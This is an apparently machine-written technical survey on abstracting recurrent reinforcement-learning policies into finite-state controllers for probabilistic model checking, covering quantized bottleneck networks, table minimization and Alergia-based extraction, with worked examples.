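# Finite-state abstractions of recurrent reinforcement-learning policies for probabilistic model checking

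## Recurrent policies, partial observability and finite-state controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions by rewarding it when things go well. An agent that cannot observe everything relevant to its choices needs some memory of what it has seen. Designers usually provide this memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next as a vector of real numbers. The resulting policy, or rule for choosing actions, can perform well but is hard to analyse exactly. Probabilistic model checkers, which compute the chance of a success or an accident from a mathematical model, generally require a system with finitely many states, and a vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values. Finite-state abstraction replaces the vector with a finite set of memory values, so that a model checker can analyse the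 simplified controller together with a model of its environment.

The technique belongs to formal verification, in which engineers prove that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, stress that the proof applies to the model and not to the system itself, so the kind of model matters a good deal.

### Markov chains, decisions and hidden states

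A Markov chain is a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, with no decisions involved. For example, in each minute an oven that is warming up goes from cold to hot with probability one half, and once hot it stays hot.

Suppose a cook wants to bake a soufflé in this oven. Every minute the cook either waits or puts the soufflé in. It rises if the oven is hot and is ruined if the oven is cold, and both outcomes are final. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov chain in which the agent picks an action in each state and the action determines the transition probabilities. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It often has a reward $R(s,a)$ as well. If a lamp lights up when the oven is hot, the cook only has to wait for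 the lamp.

If the lamp breaks, the cook faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations $Z$ and a function $O$ that assigns an observation to every state. The agent receives only $O(s)$, not $s$. The cold oven and the hot oven now give the same observation, so the cook has to count minutes. The soufflé example is adapted from *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), where the two actions are "wait" and "commit".

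Memory matters even when observations carry information. The running example in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) is a small maze where two positions look identical to the agent, but the best move is right in one and left in the other. The agent can tell them apart only by the path it took to get there.

The fullest useful summary of the past is a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system may be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

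$$b'(s') \propto \sum_{s} b(s)\, T(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{if } O(s') = z, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The cook's belief that the oven is hot takes the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, never repeating, so an oven with only two states can produce infinitely many beliefs.

### Memory in a network and in a finite machine

A recurrent policy does not compute beliefs explicitly. It keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of $d$ real numbers, and consists of an update and an action rule:

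$$h_t = \delta_\theta(h_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad a_t \sim \alpha_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

The update $\delta_\theta$ combines the newest observation $z_t$ with the old hidden state, and the action rule $\alpha_\theta$ turns the result into probabilities over actions, where $\theta$ denotes the network's trained weights. Most designers build the update from a standard component, either a long short-term memory (LSTM) or a gated recurrent unit (GRU). Designers don't specify what the hidden state should store. Training adjusts the weights until the stored numbers are useful for earning reward, and the meaning of those numbers is usually unclear.

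A finite-state controller has the same two parts but a finite memory. It is a tuple $(N, n_0, \alpha, \delta)$, where $N$ is a finite set of memory nodes, $n_0$ is the initial node, $\alpha(a \mid n, z)$ is the action rule and $\delta(n, z)$ is the update rule. In node $n$, on observation $z$, the controller draws an action from $\alpha(\cdot \mid n, z)$ and moves to node $\delta(n, z)$. In some versions the update is random or also depends on the chosen action.

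Adding a second node to a finite-state controller can be enough to satisfy a specification. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) describes an agent that sees "blue" in three different states and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. With one node, the agent can only choose "up" with some fixed probability and "down" otherwise when it sees blue. With two nodes, it can go up in node 0, switch to node 1, go down there and switch back, which meets the requirement.

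A controller can be a Moore machine, whose action depends only on the current memory node, or a Mealy machine, whose action also depends on the current observation. If the cook has a working lamp again, a Moore machine needs a "wait" node and a "bake" node, and it moves between them based on the lamp. A Mealy machine needs only one node, in which it waits if the lamp is dark and bakes if it is lit.

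*Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, 2010) generalized the comparison. A Mealy machine can copy any Moore machine without extra nodes, but converting a Mealy machine to a Moore machine can multiply the number of nodes by the number of possible outputs. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses Mealy machines because they can need fewer nodes. Carr and his co-authors use the name "Moore machine" for controllers whose action depends on the observation, which are Mealy machines under the standard definition.

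### Properties, and how to get a number for them

A reachability property bounds the probability of ever entering a given set of states. For example, $P_{\geq 0.9}(\lozenge\, \mathit{goal})$ requires that the agent eventually reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, where the diamond means "eventually". A safety property sets an upper bound on the probability of reaching bad states. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives the example $P_{\leq 0.1}(\lozenge\, \mathit{crit})$, which allows at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a critical state. Expected-reward properties bound an average total, such as minutes or fuel used. For example, $E_{\leq 30}(\lozenge\, \mathit{goal})$ allows an expected total of at most 30 before the agent reaches the goal. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators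 such as "always" and "until", can also express requirements about the order of events.

Once a controller fixes every choice, a POMDP becomes a Markov chain whose states pair an environment state with a memory node. The probability $v(s)$ of reaching the target from state $s$ follows from linear equations. It is 1 at the target, and everywhere else it is the average of the successor states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities.

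The cook with the broken lamp shows how this works. Let a one-node controller put the soufflé in with probability $\varepsilon$ each minute. From a hot oven success is certain sooner or later, so $v(\mathit{hot}) = 1$. From a cold one,

$$v(\mathit{cold}) = (1-\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, v(\mathit{cold}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad v(\mathit{cold}) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

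With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the soufflé rises with probability 0.980. The ruined state leads only to itself, so its equation, $v = v$, holds for any number. The correct values are the smallest solution of the whole system, which gives the ruined state the value 0.

A controller with $|N|$ nodes in a model with $|S|$ states gives at most $|S| \times |N|$ such equations. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) notes that checking a fixed strategy of this kind takes polynomial time, and that model checkers such as PRISM and Storm handle Markov chains with billions of states.

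A recurrent network has no such finite list. Each new sequence of observations can produce a hidden vector that has never occurred before, and every new vector needs its own equation. Hudák and colleagues therefore describe the network's exact value as intractable in general, and researchers estimate it by running the policy many times in a simulator. These estimates may be good enough for average reward, but they can easily miss rare accidents. If a policy fails once in ten thousand runs, a thousand simulated runs will contain no failure about nine times in ten.

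### Why the controller does not come straight from the model

When the model is available and fully observable, there is little reason to train a network first and simplify it afterwards, because linear programming finds the best reachability probability of an MDP in polynomial time. That option is not available under partial observability, so training a network first can make sense even when the model is available.

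One obstacle is that the best policy may need unlimited memory. A cook who waits $n$ minutes before baking succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. Each extra minute raises this probability but requires another memory node, and no policy attains the optimum of 1. A seven-node controller that counts six minutes reaches 0.984, only slightly more than the single random node above. Randomness can replace some memory, which is one reason small controllers often do better than expected.

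The general problem is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability of reaching a target to within one third for every POMDP, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. Approximation to any precision is possible in principle for some other objectives. These include discounted rewards, where later rewards count for geometrically less and so the distant future hardly matters, and safety objectives, where the agent tries to avoid bad states forever.

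Fixing the amount of memory in advance makes the questions decidable, though not easy, as a comparison by Asadi and colleagues shows:

| Question | Any policy | Constant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy reach the goal with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can a policy reach the goal with at least a given probability? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

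NP-complete problems have no known efficient general method, ETR-complete problems are at least as hard, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. Finite-memory policies can also be large. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) proves that restricting policies to finite memory makes a broad class of probability-1 questions decidable, but the memory required can be exponential in the size of the model.

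Practical solvers compute approximations, but they are also limited by problem size. Belief-based solvers explore the beliefs the agent could hold. According to Hudák and colleagues, the computation needed for one belief update grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. PRISM and Storm can stop this exploration early and still compute correct lower and upper bounds on the best reachability probability, but, as Fijalkow and colleagues point out, the two bounds are not guaranteed to meet in general.

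Search-based solvers search the space of controllers directly, and that space is very large. The maze of Andriushchenko and colleagues has eleven states, four actions and six observations. A deterministic two-node controller for it must pick one of eight combinations of action and next node for each of the twelve pairs of node and observation, which gives $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, possible controllers. Their method discards whole families of candidates at a time, which helps a lot, but the number of candidates still grows very quickly with model size.

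Deep reinforcement learning avoids both kinds of enumeration by learning from simulated runs, and it handles far larger state spaces, but the resulting policy has no guarantee. Extraction, which is any procedure that produces a finite-state controller from a trained recurrent policy, tries to recover that guarantee. The underlying problem remains undecidable. If a controller fails the check, the training or the extraction may simply have gone badly, and a better controller may exist.

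### From grammars to verified policies

Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks predates deep learning. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small networks to accept or reject binary strings according to a hidden rule. They divided each neuron's range into equal intervals, treated each visited cell of the resulting grid as a state, recorded the transitions each symbol caused between cells, and merged redundant states. This recovered the correct automaton for a randomly generated ten-state rule. The automaton classified all 65,535 test strings correctly, although the networks themselves misclassified a few, usually under 1%. Watrous and Kuhn also demonstrated an extraction method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991).

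Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked more closely at the quality of the extracted rules. The hidden states of well-trained networks tended to form separate clusters, which is presumably why a coarse grid works. The networks also grew less reliable on long inputs. With the largest training set, the average error rose from 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols to 4.6% on strings of 100, which Omlin and Giles attribute to drift in the internal representation. An exact automaton does not drift, so it can be more accurate than the network it was extracted from, but for the same reason it is not a faithful copy of that network.

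These networks only classified strings and did not choose actions or affect an environment. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extended the idea to policies in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They inserted a discretizing component, called a quantized bottleneck network, into trained recurrent policies and extracted Moore machines. One of these machines played the Atari game Pong perfectly with three memory states and ten discrete observations. They aimed to understand the policies and did no model checking.

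Carr, Jansen, Topcu and their co-authors added the model checker between 2019 and 2021. In the 2019 version, the network supplied only the action rule, and the researchers wrote the memory update by hand, for instance by changing node whenever an observation recurred. The 2020 version also took the memory structure from the network, using a modified quantized bottleneck. The 2021 journal article extended the method to any requirement in linear temporal logic and reported verified controllers for POMDPs with up to millions of states. The researchers trained these networks mostly on example runs, which they generated by first solving the fully observable version of the model. Hudák and colleagues object that training that depends on the model in this way does not scale and relies on suboptimal approximations. Their 2026 system, Lexpop, trains the network by reinforcement learning in a fast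 simulator and uses the model checker only after extracting the controller.

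## Quantizing the network's memory and reading off a Moore machine

Koul and colleagues start from a recurrent policy that already performs well, rather than giving the network a discrete memory while it learns. DOLCE, an early system described in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, used the second approach. It clustered its own hidden states during training, on the assumption that each was a noisy version of one of a finite set of states. Koul and colleagues found training from scratch difficult on non-trivial problems and could not produce a strong Atari player that way, even where an ordinary recurrent network learned with relative ease. They therefore discretize a trained network. They expect its hidden state to track a few discrete facts in many cases, and they look for an encoding that exposes those facts.

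### From a trained policy to a discrete one

The researchers first run the trained policy in its environment and record, at every step, the observation, the feature vector $f_t$ that the network computes from it, and the hidden state $h_t$. The features matter when observations are images, because the recurrent part of the network receives the features rather than the pixels. In a POMDP with a finite set of observations, the observations are already discrete.

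The later stages of the method depend on how varied these runs are. For Atari, Koul and colleagues let the network play normally for a random number of steps, then replaced its action with a random one 30% of the time for the rest of the episode. They found that this made the later stages more robust.

They then train two quantized bottleneck networks (QBNs), one on the recorded features and one on the recorded hidden states. A QBN is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a middle layer. An encoder $E$ leads into that layer and a decoder $D$ leads out of it, and in a QBN the middle layer can hold only a few discrete values:

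$$b(x) = D(\mathrm{quantize}(E(x))).$$

This training is fast because a QBN only has to copy single vectors, without learning their order in time. The QBN restricts the memory by allowing each unit in its middle layer only a small number of values, so the layer can be wider than the hidden state it encodes. The Atari policies had 32 numbers in their hidden state, and their bottlenecks had 64 or 128 units.

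A trained QBN outputs almost the same vector it receives. Koul and colleagues insert one QBN between the feature layers and the recurrent part, and another between the recurrent part's output and its input at the next step. If reconstruction were perfect, the policy would behave as before. In practice, small errors remain, and when these hurt performance, the researchers fine-tune the modified network on the recorded runs.

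Fine-tuning trains the modified network to match the original network's full probability distribution over actions. Koul and colleagues also tried training it to output the same action as the original, which was much less stable. They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the distribution carries more information. A network that prefers "left" by 51% to 49% and one that prefers it by 99% to 1% both go left most often, but a tiny disturbance of the memory can reverse the first network's preference while hardly affecting the second's.

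### Three levels, and a gradient that is not there

Koul and colleagues used three levels, $-1$, $0$ and $1$, because they hoped that people could read them as negative, absent and positive influence. A bottleneck of $B$ units can therefore produce at most $3^B$ codes, which is 81 for four units and 6,561 for eight. For 64 units the limit is about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$, but the policy visits very few of these codes, and the largest Atari machine had 2,621.

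The encoder's outputs must lie between $-1$ and $1$ before rounding. The usual function for this is the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, but it rarely leaves a unit at zero. Its slope at zero is 1, the steepest anywhere on the curve, so a small change in the input moves the output away from zero at once. Training also pushes hardest on a unit where the slope is greatest. Koul and colleagues replace it with

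$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x).$$

At zero, the slopes of the two terms, $1.5$ and $-1.5$, cancel. Close to zero the function behaves like $4x^3$, which is nearly flat, but it still approaches $-1$ and $1$ for large negative and positive inputs. An input of 0.2 gives 0.20 under $\tanh$ and 0.03 under $\phi$. If the quantizer rounds to the nearest level, inputs between about $-0.55$ and $0.55$ become zero under $\tanh$, compared with inputs between about $-0.79$ and $0.79$ under $\phi$.

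A small example can be worked by hand. Take a hidden state with two numbers, $h = (0.5, -0.7)$, and an encoder with three units that compute $h_1 - h_2$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + 2h_2$:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the activation | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| After $\phi$ | 0.75 | −0.42 | −0.58 |
| Code | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Code if $\tanh$ replaced $\phi$ | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The hidden state $(0.5, -0.75)$ has the same code, $(1, 0, -1)$, so the decoder returns the same vector for both states. At $(0.5, -0.8)$ the second unit just crosses the boundary and the code becomes $(1, -1, -1)$. A difference of a few hundredths in the hidden state can therefore determine whether two histories share a memory node.

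Rounding causes a problem for training. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which asks how much the error would change if a weight changed slightly. A step function gives no useful answer: its slope is zero between the jumps and undefined at them, so the encoder would never learn. Koul and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, one way around the difficulty that Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, examine. On the forward pass the quantizer rounds as usual. On the backward pass the software pretends that rounding did nothing and, as Koul and colleagues put it on their conference poster, sets its gradient to 1. For a unit with input $x$ and rounded output $q$, the error $L$ then has the approximate gradient

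$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} \cdot 1 \cdot \phi'(x).$$

In the example above, the second unit passes on 0, but training adjusts it as if it had passed on $-0.42$. This heuristic works well in practice, and *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* partly justifies it by showing that it acts as a first-order approximation of the gradient. Some other extraction methods instead use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth, random approximation of a discrete choice.

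### The code has to travel round the loop

A discrete code becomes the policy's memory only if the next step starts from that code and from nothing else. Let $\hat{h}_t$ and $\hat{f}_t$ be the codes of the hidden state and the features, with subscripts marking which QBN an encoder or decoder belongs to. With the QBN inside the feedback loop, the update is

$$\hat{h}_t = \mathrm{quantize}\Big(E_h\big(\delta_\theta(D_h(\hat{h}_{t-1}),\, D_f(\hat{f}_t))\big)\Big).$$

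Everything on the right depends on the old code and the new observation code, so the same pair always gives the same next code, as a finite-state machine requires. The action rule must also use the decoded code, or the action would not be a function of the memory node.

Now suppose the quantizer only reads the hidden state, and the network keeps using the unrounded vector. For example, a policy's memory might be a simple timer, a single number that starts at 0 and grows by 0.2 at each step. Its first four values, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, round to the codes 0, 0, 0 and 1. Code 0 therefore leads to code 0 twice and then, on the same observation, to code 1, because rounding removes the differences between 0, 0.2 and 0.4 that record how many steps have passed.

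Putting the quantizer inside the loop removes this ambiguity but breaks the timer. The memory goes from 0 to 0.2, the quantizer rounds it to 0, and every later step repeats this. Inserting the quantizer can therefore change behaviour a lot even when each reconstruction error is small, and fine-tuning has to rearrange the codes until every count has its own code.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu adapted the method to POMDPs with finitely many observations, so they need only the memory QBN. In their 2021 article, they place it "directly before the softmax layer", the final layer that turns the memory into action probabilities. They then simulate the modified network and record the next code after each combination of current code, action and observation. They note that the same combination may lead to different next codes.

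That remark helps settle what their network feeds back. If only the code returned to the recurrent layer, a given code, action and observation could have just one successor, because the network's update is deterministic. Some continuous quantity must therefore carry over from step to step. Their recurrent layer is an LSTM, which passes its state to itself internally, and a QBN between that layer and the softmax layer leaves this internal connection intact. Their text also says the decoder outputs the discrete vector, whereas the decoder of Koul and colleagues turns the code back into a hidden state. Taken literally, the text's account of the decoder leaves nothing of the right shape to return to the LSTM.

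Most likely, the network carries its unrounded state forward from step to step, and the codes are labels attached to that state. One passage suggests that the rounded values are fed back instead, since it describes discretizing the activation function of the recurrent node itself. But an LSTM carries forward both an output vector and a separate cell-state vector, and rounding the output would still leave the cell state continuous.

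The extracted update rule therefore summarises what tended to happen in the recorded steps. If 70 steps with the same code, action and observation led to node 1 and 30 led to node 2, a deterministic table can keep only one of the two, and Carr and colleagues give no rule for choosing. They mention a random update as an alternative, which would go to node 1 with probability 0.7. This also differs from the network, where the history determines the node. They judge that a random update doesn't justify the extra sampling, since a few more memory nodes can separate the cases and their results level off as nodes are added. The result is still a finite-state controller that a model checker can analyse, but it corresponds less closely to the network than one extracted with the method of Koul and colleagues.

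The symbol $B_h$ also has more than one meaning in these papers. Koul and colleagues use it for the number of units in the memory bottleneck. In the 2020 paper, Carr and colleagues introduce it as a number of neurons that bounds the number of memory nodes, but a few paragraphs later they use it for the bound itself. The 2021 article has $3^{B_h}$ codes, but also plots in which $B_h$ is the maximum number of memory nodes. With $B_h = 8$, the first meaning allows 6,561 nodes and the second allows only eight. In the experiments, $B_h$ seems to be the number of nodes, because Carr and colleagues describe the controllers at $B_h = 1$ as having a single node and therefore no memory, whereas a single three-level unit could tell three situations apart.

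### Cells that no run has filled

After adding the quantizers, Koul and colleagues run the network again and record the previous memory code, observation code, new memory code and action at every step. If $p$ distinct memory codes and $q$ distinct observation codes occur, they build a table with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, where each cell holds the next memory code. Each row also has an action, so the table describes a Moore machine. Carr and colleagues use a column for every pair of action and observation, because their memory update may depend on the action too. They also keep the full distribution over actions, whereas the Moore machine has a single action per memory code.

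The table's cells are filled only from recorded runs. The largest Atari machine has 2,621 memory codes and 2,605 observation codes, so its table has about 6.8 million cells. Each recorded step fills at most one cell, so filling the whole table would take at least 6.8 million steps. In a game that repeats itself, most cells would stay empty however long the recording lasted.

A cell can be empty because the environment cannot produce that observation while the controller is in that node, which is harmless, or because the combination is possible but rare and the recording missed it. The table alone doesn't show which. Unlike a simulation, a model checker follows every transition that has a positive probability, however small, so someone has to decide what the controller does in the missing cases, and that choice affects the verified number.

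If a node has no recorded transition for an observation, the controller could stay in that node, or it could move to a special failure node, with every such visit counted as an accident, which is a cautious choice for a safety property. When the quantizer sits inside the loop, it is better to compute the missing transition with the quantized network. The engineer decodes the node and the observation, runs the update once and encodes the result. The result may be a code that no run ever visited, which adds a new row with its own gaps. This process must end, since there are at most $3^B$ codes, but with 64 units that bound is too large to help in practice. The computed transitions may also be poor, because the QBNs learned only to reproduce recorded vectors, but they are the ones the quantized network would make. If the unrounded state circulates, as it probably does in the version of Carr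 and colleagues, this option is unavailable, because a code no longer determines what the network would do next.

### Minimizing the table

The raw table usually has far more nodes than are needed to reproduce the behaviour, because nothing in training pushes the network to give equivalent situations the same code. The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* outlines the standard method for reducing a table without gaps. The method groups the nodes by output, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same input, and repeats the splitting until nothing changes. The remaining groups are the nodes of the smallest machine that gives the same outputs on every possible input sequence.

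Koul and colleagues use a method that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for simplifying incompletely specified machines, whose tables have blank cells. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968) explain it step by step in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*. The method first crosses out every pair of nodes whose outputs conflict. For each remaining pair, it lists the pairs of successors, input by input, that would also have to be compatible. A blank cell imposes no condition. It then crosses out each pair that relies on a crossed-out pair, and repeats this until nothing changes. The surviving pairs combine into larger sets whose nodes are all compatible with one another. Finally, the method picks a collection of these sets that covers every node and is closed, meaning that on each input all members of a set move into the same set in the collection.

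In the circuit that Ebersole and Lecoq design, a blank stands for a transition that cannot occur, so the designer may fill it in any convenient way. The algorithm fills blanks in an extracted table just as freely, although there a blank means only that no recorded run made that transition.

Consider a small robot with two actions, "go" and "stop", and a sensor that reports "clear" or "obstacle". Suppose the recorded runs give this table:

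| Node | Action | Next node on "clear" | Next node on "obstacle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | B | C |
| B | go | A | never seen |
| C | stop | A | C |

Nodes A and B have the same action. On "clear" they lead to each other, which is compatible with merging them, and on "obstacle" row B is blank, so it doesn't conflict with row A. The minimizer merges them, and the new two-node machine moves to C on every obstacle. This fills the blank in row B with an invented entry, which in this case happens to make the robot cautious. The robot in node B now stops at an obstacle, although no run showed the network doing so and the network might have driven on.

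There may be more than one smallest machine consistent with the recorded runs. Suppose the robot does not return from C to A when the path clears, but enters a fourth node, D, in which it drives past the obstacle and ignores the sensor. Node D has the action "go", stays in D on "obstacle" and returns to A on "clear". Nodes A and D are incompatible because the robot stops after an obstacle in A but keeps driving in D. Node B is compatible with either. If B merges with A, the robot in B stops at an obstacle. If B merges with D, the robot drives into it. Both machines have three nodes, which is the minimum, and both agree with every recorded run. The algorithm minimizes only the number of nodes, so it does not favour the safe machine.

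Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues explain in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* that once an incomplete machine reaches an undefined entry, it may produce any output from then on. A smaller machine is therefore compatible with the original, meaning it does nothing the original rules out, but not equivalent to it. Finding the smallest machine can be done efficiently for complete tables but is NP-complete for incomplete ones.

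Koul and colleagues call their minimized machines equivalent to the originals, which is true for the recorded transitions but not guaranteed beyond them. There is some evidence of a difference in practice. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), minimized machines scored lower than unminimized ones on two control tasks with random elements, Acrobot and LunarLander, whereas the scores of equivalent machines would differ only by sampling noise. Danesh and colleagues prefer the unminimized machine for another reason: minimization merges situations that a person would see as unrelated. In their minimized machine for Pong, very different moments of the game lead to the same node.

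For verification, it is safer to fill in the missing entries in the transition table before minimizing, using either the quantized network or an explicit failure node, so that the minimizer does not choose them itself. This makes the table larger, and often the final machine as well.

### Checks against known machines

The correct machine is unknown for most policies, so Koul and colleagues also tested the procedure on tasks whose smallest machine is known. There they could compare the extracted machine with the correct one state by state. This is a stricter test than a score, because a wrong machine can still score well on the sequences used in the test.

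They designed one family of tasks themselves, the Mode Counter environments. The environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to name the current mode at every step. The agent receives a number between 0 and 1, which reveals the mode at some steps and is noise at others. In the Amnesia version, each mode lasts one step and the number always reveals it, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the number is always noise, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and the number reveals it only on the first, so the agent must remember the mode and count the steps until the number is next informative.

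The policies were small, with four features and eight numbers of hidden state, and they learned by imitating the known optimal behaviour, which they matched perfectly. Koul and colleagues then tried each combination of four or eight units in the two bottlenecks, four configurations per task:

| Task | Nodes in the smallest correct machine | Memory codes before minimization | Nodes after minimization |
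|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4 | 6 to 7 | 4 in all four configurations |
| Blind | 10 | 12 to 13 in three configurations | 10 in all four configurations |
| Tracker | 10 | 23 to 91 | 10 in three configurations, 50 in one |

The remaining entry for Blind lists five codes before minimization and ten after. Minimization cannot add nodes, so this is probably a misprint.

Eleven of the twelve configurations thus produced exactly the right machine. Fine-tuning mattered for this, since only four of the twelve are marked as not needing it in Koul and colleagues' table, although their text says most cases did not. Most of the other eight lost just 1 or 2% when the bottlenecks were inserted. The worst case was a Blind policy, which dropped to 0.78 on insertion and returned to a perfect score after fine-tuning. Blind is the pure counting task, and a quantizer in the loop can easily break counting.

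The failure was Tracker with four units in each bottleneck, which stayed at 98% accuracy after fine-tuning. Four units allow 81 codes, more than the 58 the policy used and the 10 the task needs, so it did not run out of codes. Performance was perfect with either bottleneck inserted alone, so Koul and colleagues blame the combined error of the two. The result also shows that a high score is weak evidence of correct structure, since a machine that was right 98% of the time had five times as many nodes as the correct one.

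The other test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark for extracting automata. Each grammar is a rule for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s, and "accept" and "reject" serve as the two actions. For each grammar, Koul and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on 100 strings. They then inserted a memory bottleneck of 8 or 16 units. Because the only observations are 0 and 1, the network needed no second QBN, and the transition table has only two columns. Long runs can fill most of such a table, so the benchmark is a good test of the quantizer but a weak test of what happens to empty cells.

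Eleven of these fourteen extractions gave the exact minimal machine. For grammar 4, which rejects any string with three 0s in a row, 17 or 18 codes shrank to the correct four nodes. Two of the three failures were on grammar 6, which accepts a string if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three nodes are enough for that rule, but the extracted machines had 12 and 11, with accuracies of 98% and 99%. The network itself was only 99% accurate, so the extraction may have copied a flaw from it.

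Extraction with eight units also failed on grammar 5, even though the original network classified every test string correctly. This grammar accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The quantized network got 95% right, and fine-tuning raised this only to 96%. It visited 192 codes, which minimization reduced to 115 nodes instead of four. With 16 units it visited 316 codes, which minimization reduced to the correct four. The table in Koul and colleagues' paper shows the failure on grammar 5, but their text mentions only grammar 6 as an exception, and their poster reports exact solutions for the Tomita grammars without exception.

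In the two difficult grammars, 5 and 6, every symbol changes the correct memory node, and acceptance isn't decided until the string ends. This may explain the failures, since one wrong code early in a 50-symbol string makes the count wrong for all the symbols that follow. Under grammar 1, which accepts only strings of 1s, a single 0 guarantees rejection, and the memory can hardly go wrong after that.

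## Extracting controllers from recorded behaviour

An engineer can fit a finite-state controller to a record of the network's observations and actions. This treats the network as a black box, so its architecture doesn't matter, whereas inserting a bottleneck requires access to the network's internals and often some retraining. In Lexpop, Hudák and colleagues fit controllers to recorded behaviour with two methods: Alergia, a general algorithm for learning automata, and a second neural network with a discrete memory.

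Both methods use the same data. Lexpop runs the trained policy for 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel simulations, about a million steps in all, and records every observation and action. Some benchmark models forbid certain actions in certain states. Lexpop removes these actions from the policy's choices during the runs, so the controller imitates a slightly modified version of the trained policy. This change slightly affected performance but made extraction more stable.

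### Merging histories with similar futures

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, first arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree. Every run starts at the root, and runs share nodes for as long as their observations and actions agree. Each node stores how often each action followed each observation. The tree is already a finite-state controller, but it has no loops, so it cannot continue past the end of the longest recorded run. Alergia then merges nodes to create loops.

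*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the merging order used in the software library that Lexpop uses. Red nodes are settled nodes of the final controller, and at first only the root is red. Blue nodes are the direct successors of red ones. The algorithm merges a blue node into a compatible red node, or turns it red if no red node is compatible, and continues until no blue nodes remain. If two merged nodes each have a successor for the same observation and action, those successors must merge too, or the controller would have two next nodes for that pair.

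Two nodes are compatible if the recorded behaviour after them is statistically similar. The original algorithm compared the frequencies of all symbols, which doesn't suit a policy, since the policy chooses its actions but the environment supplies the observations. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adapted the algorithm to systems with inputs and outputs by comparing output frequencies separately for each input. Its learned models were of systems that a user operates, such as slot machines, so the inputs were the user's actions. Lexpop reverses these roles, treating observations as inputs and actions as outputs.

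The test itself is short enough to work by hand. Suppose two histories of a small robot lead to nodes A and B. When the sensor then reported "clear", the robot in A went 15 times and stopped 7 times, and the robot in B went 10 times and stopped 4 times. The counts come from an example in Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016), *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective*, the version of Alergia on which Lexpop builds. With $f$ for the number of times the robot went and $n$ for the number of visits, the standard test accepts the pair if

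$$\left|\frac{f_A}{n_A} - \frac{f_B}{n_B}\right| < \left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_B}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}}.$$

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strict the test is. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.65. The difference is 0.03, so the pair passes. The algorithm repeats the test for every observation and action, and then for every pair of matching successors. If every test passes, it merges the nodes and adds their counts, which gives "go" a probability of 25/36, or 0.69.

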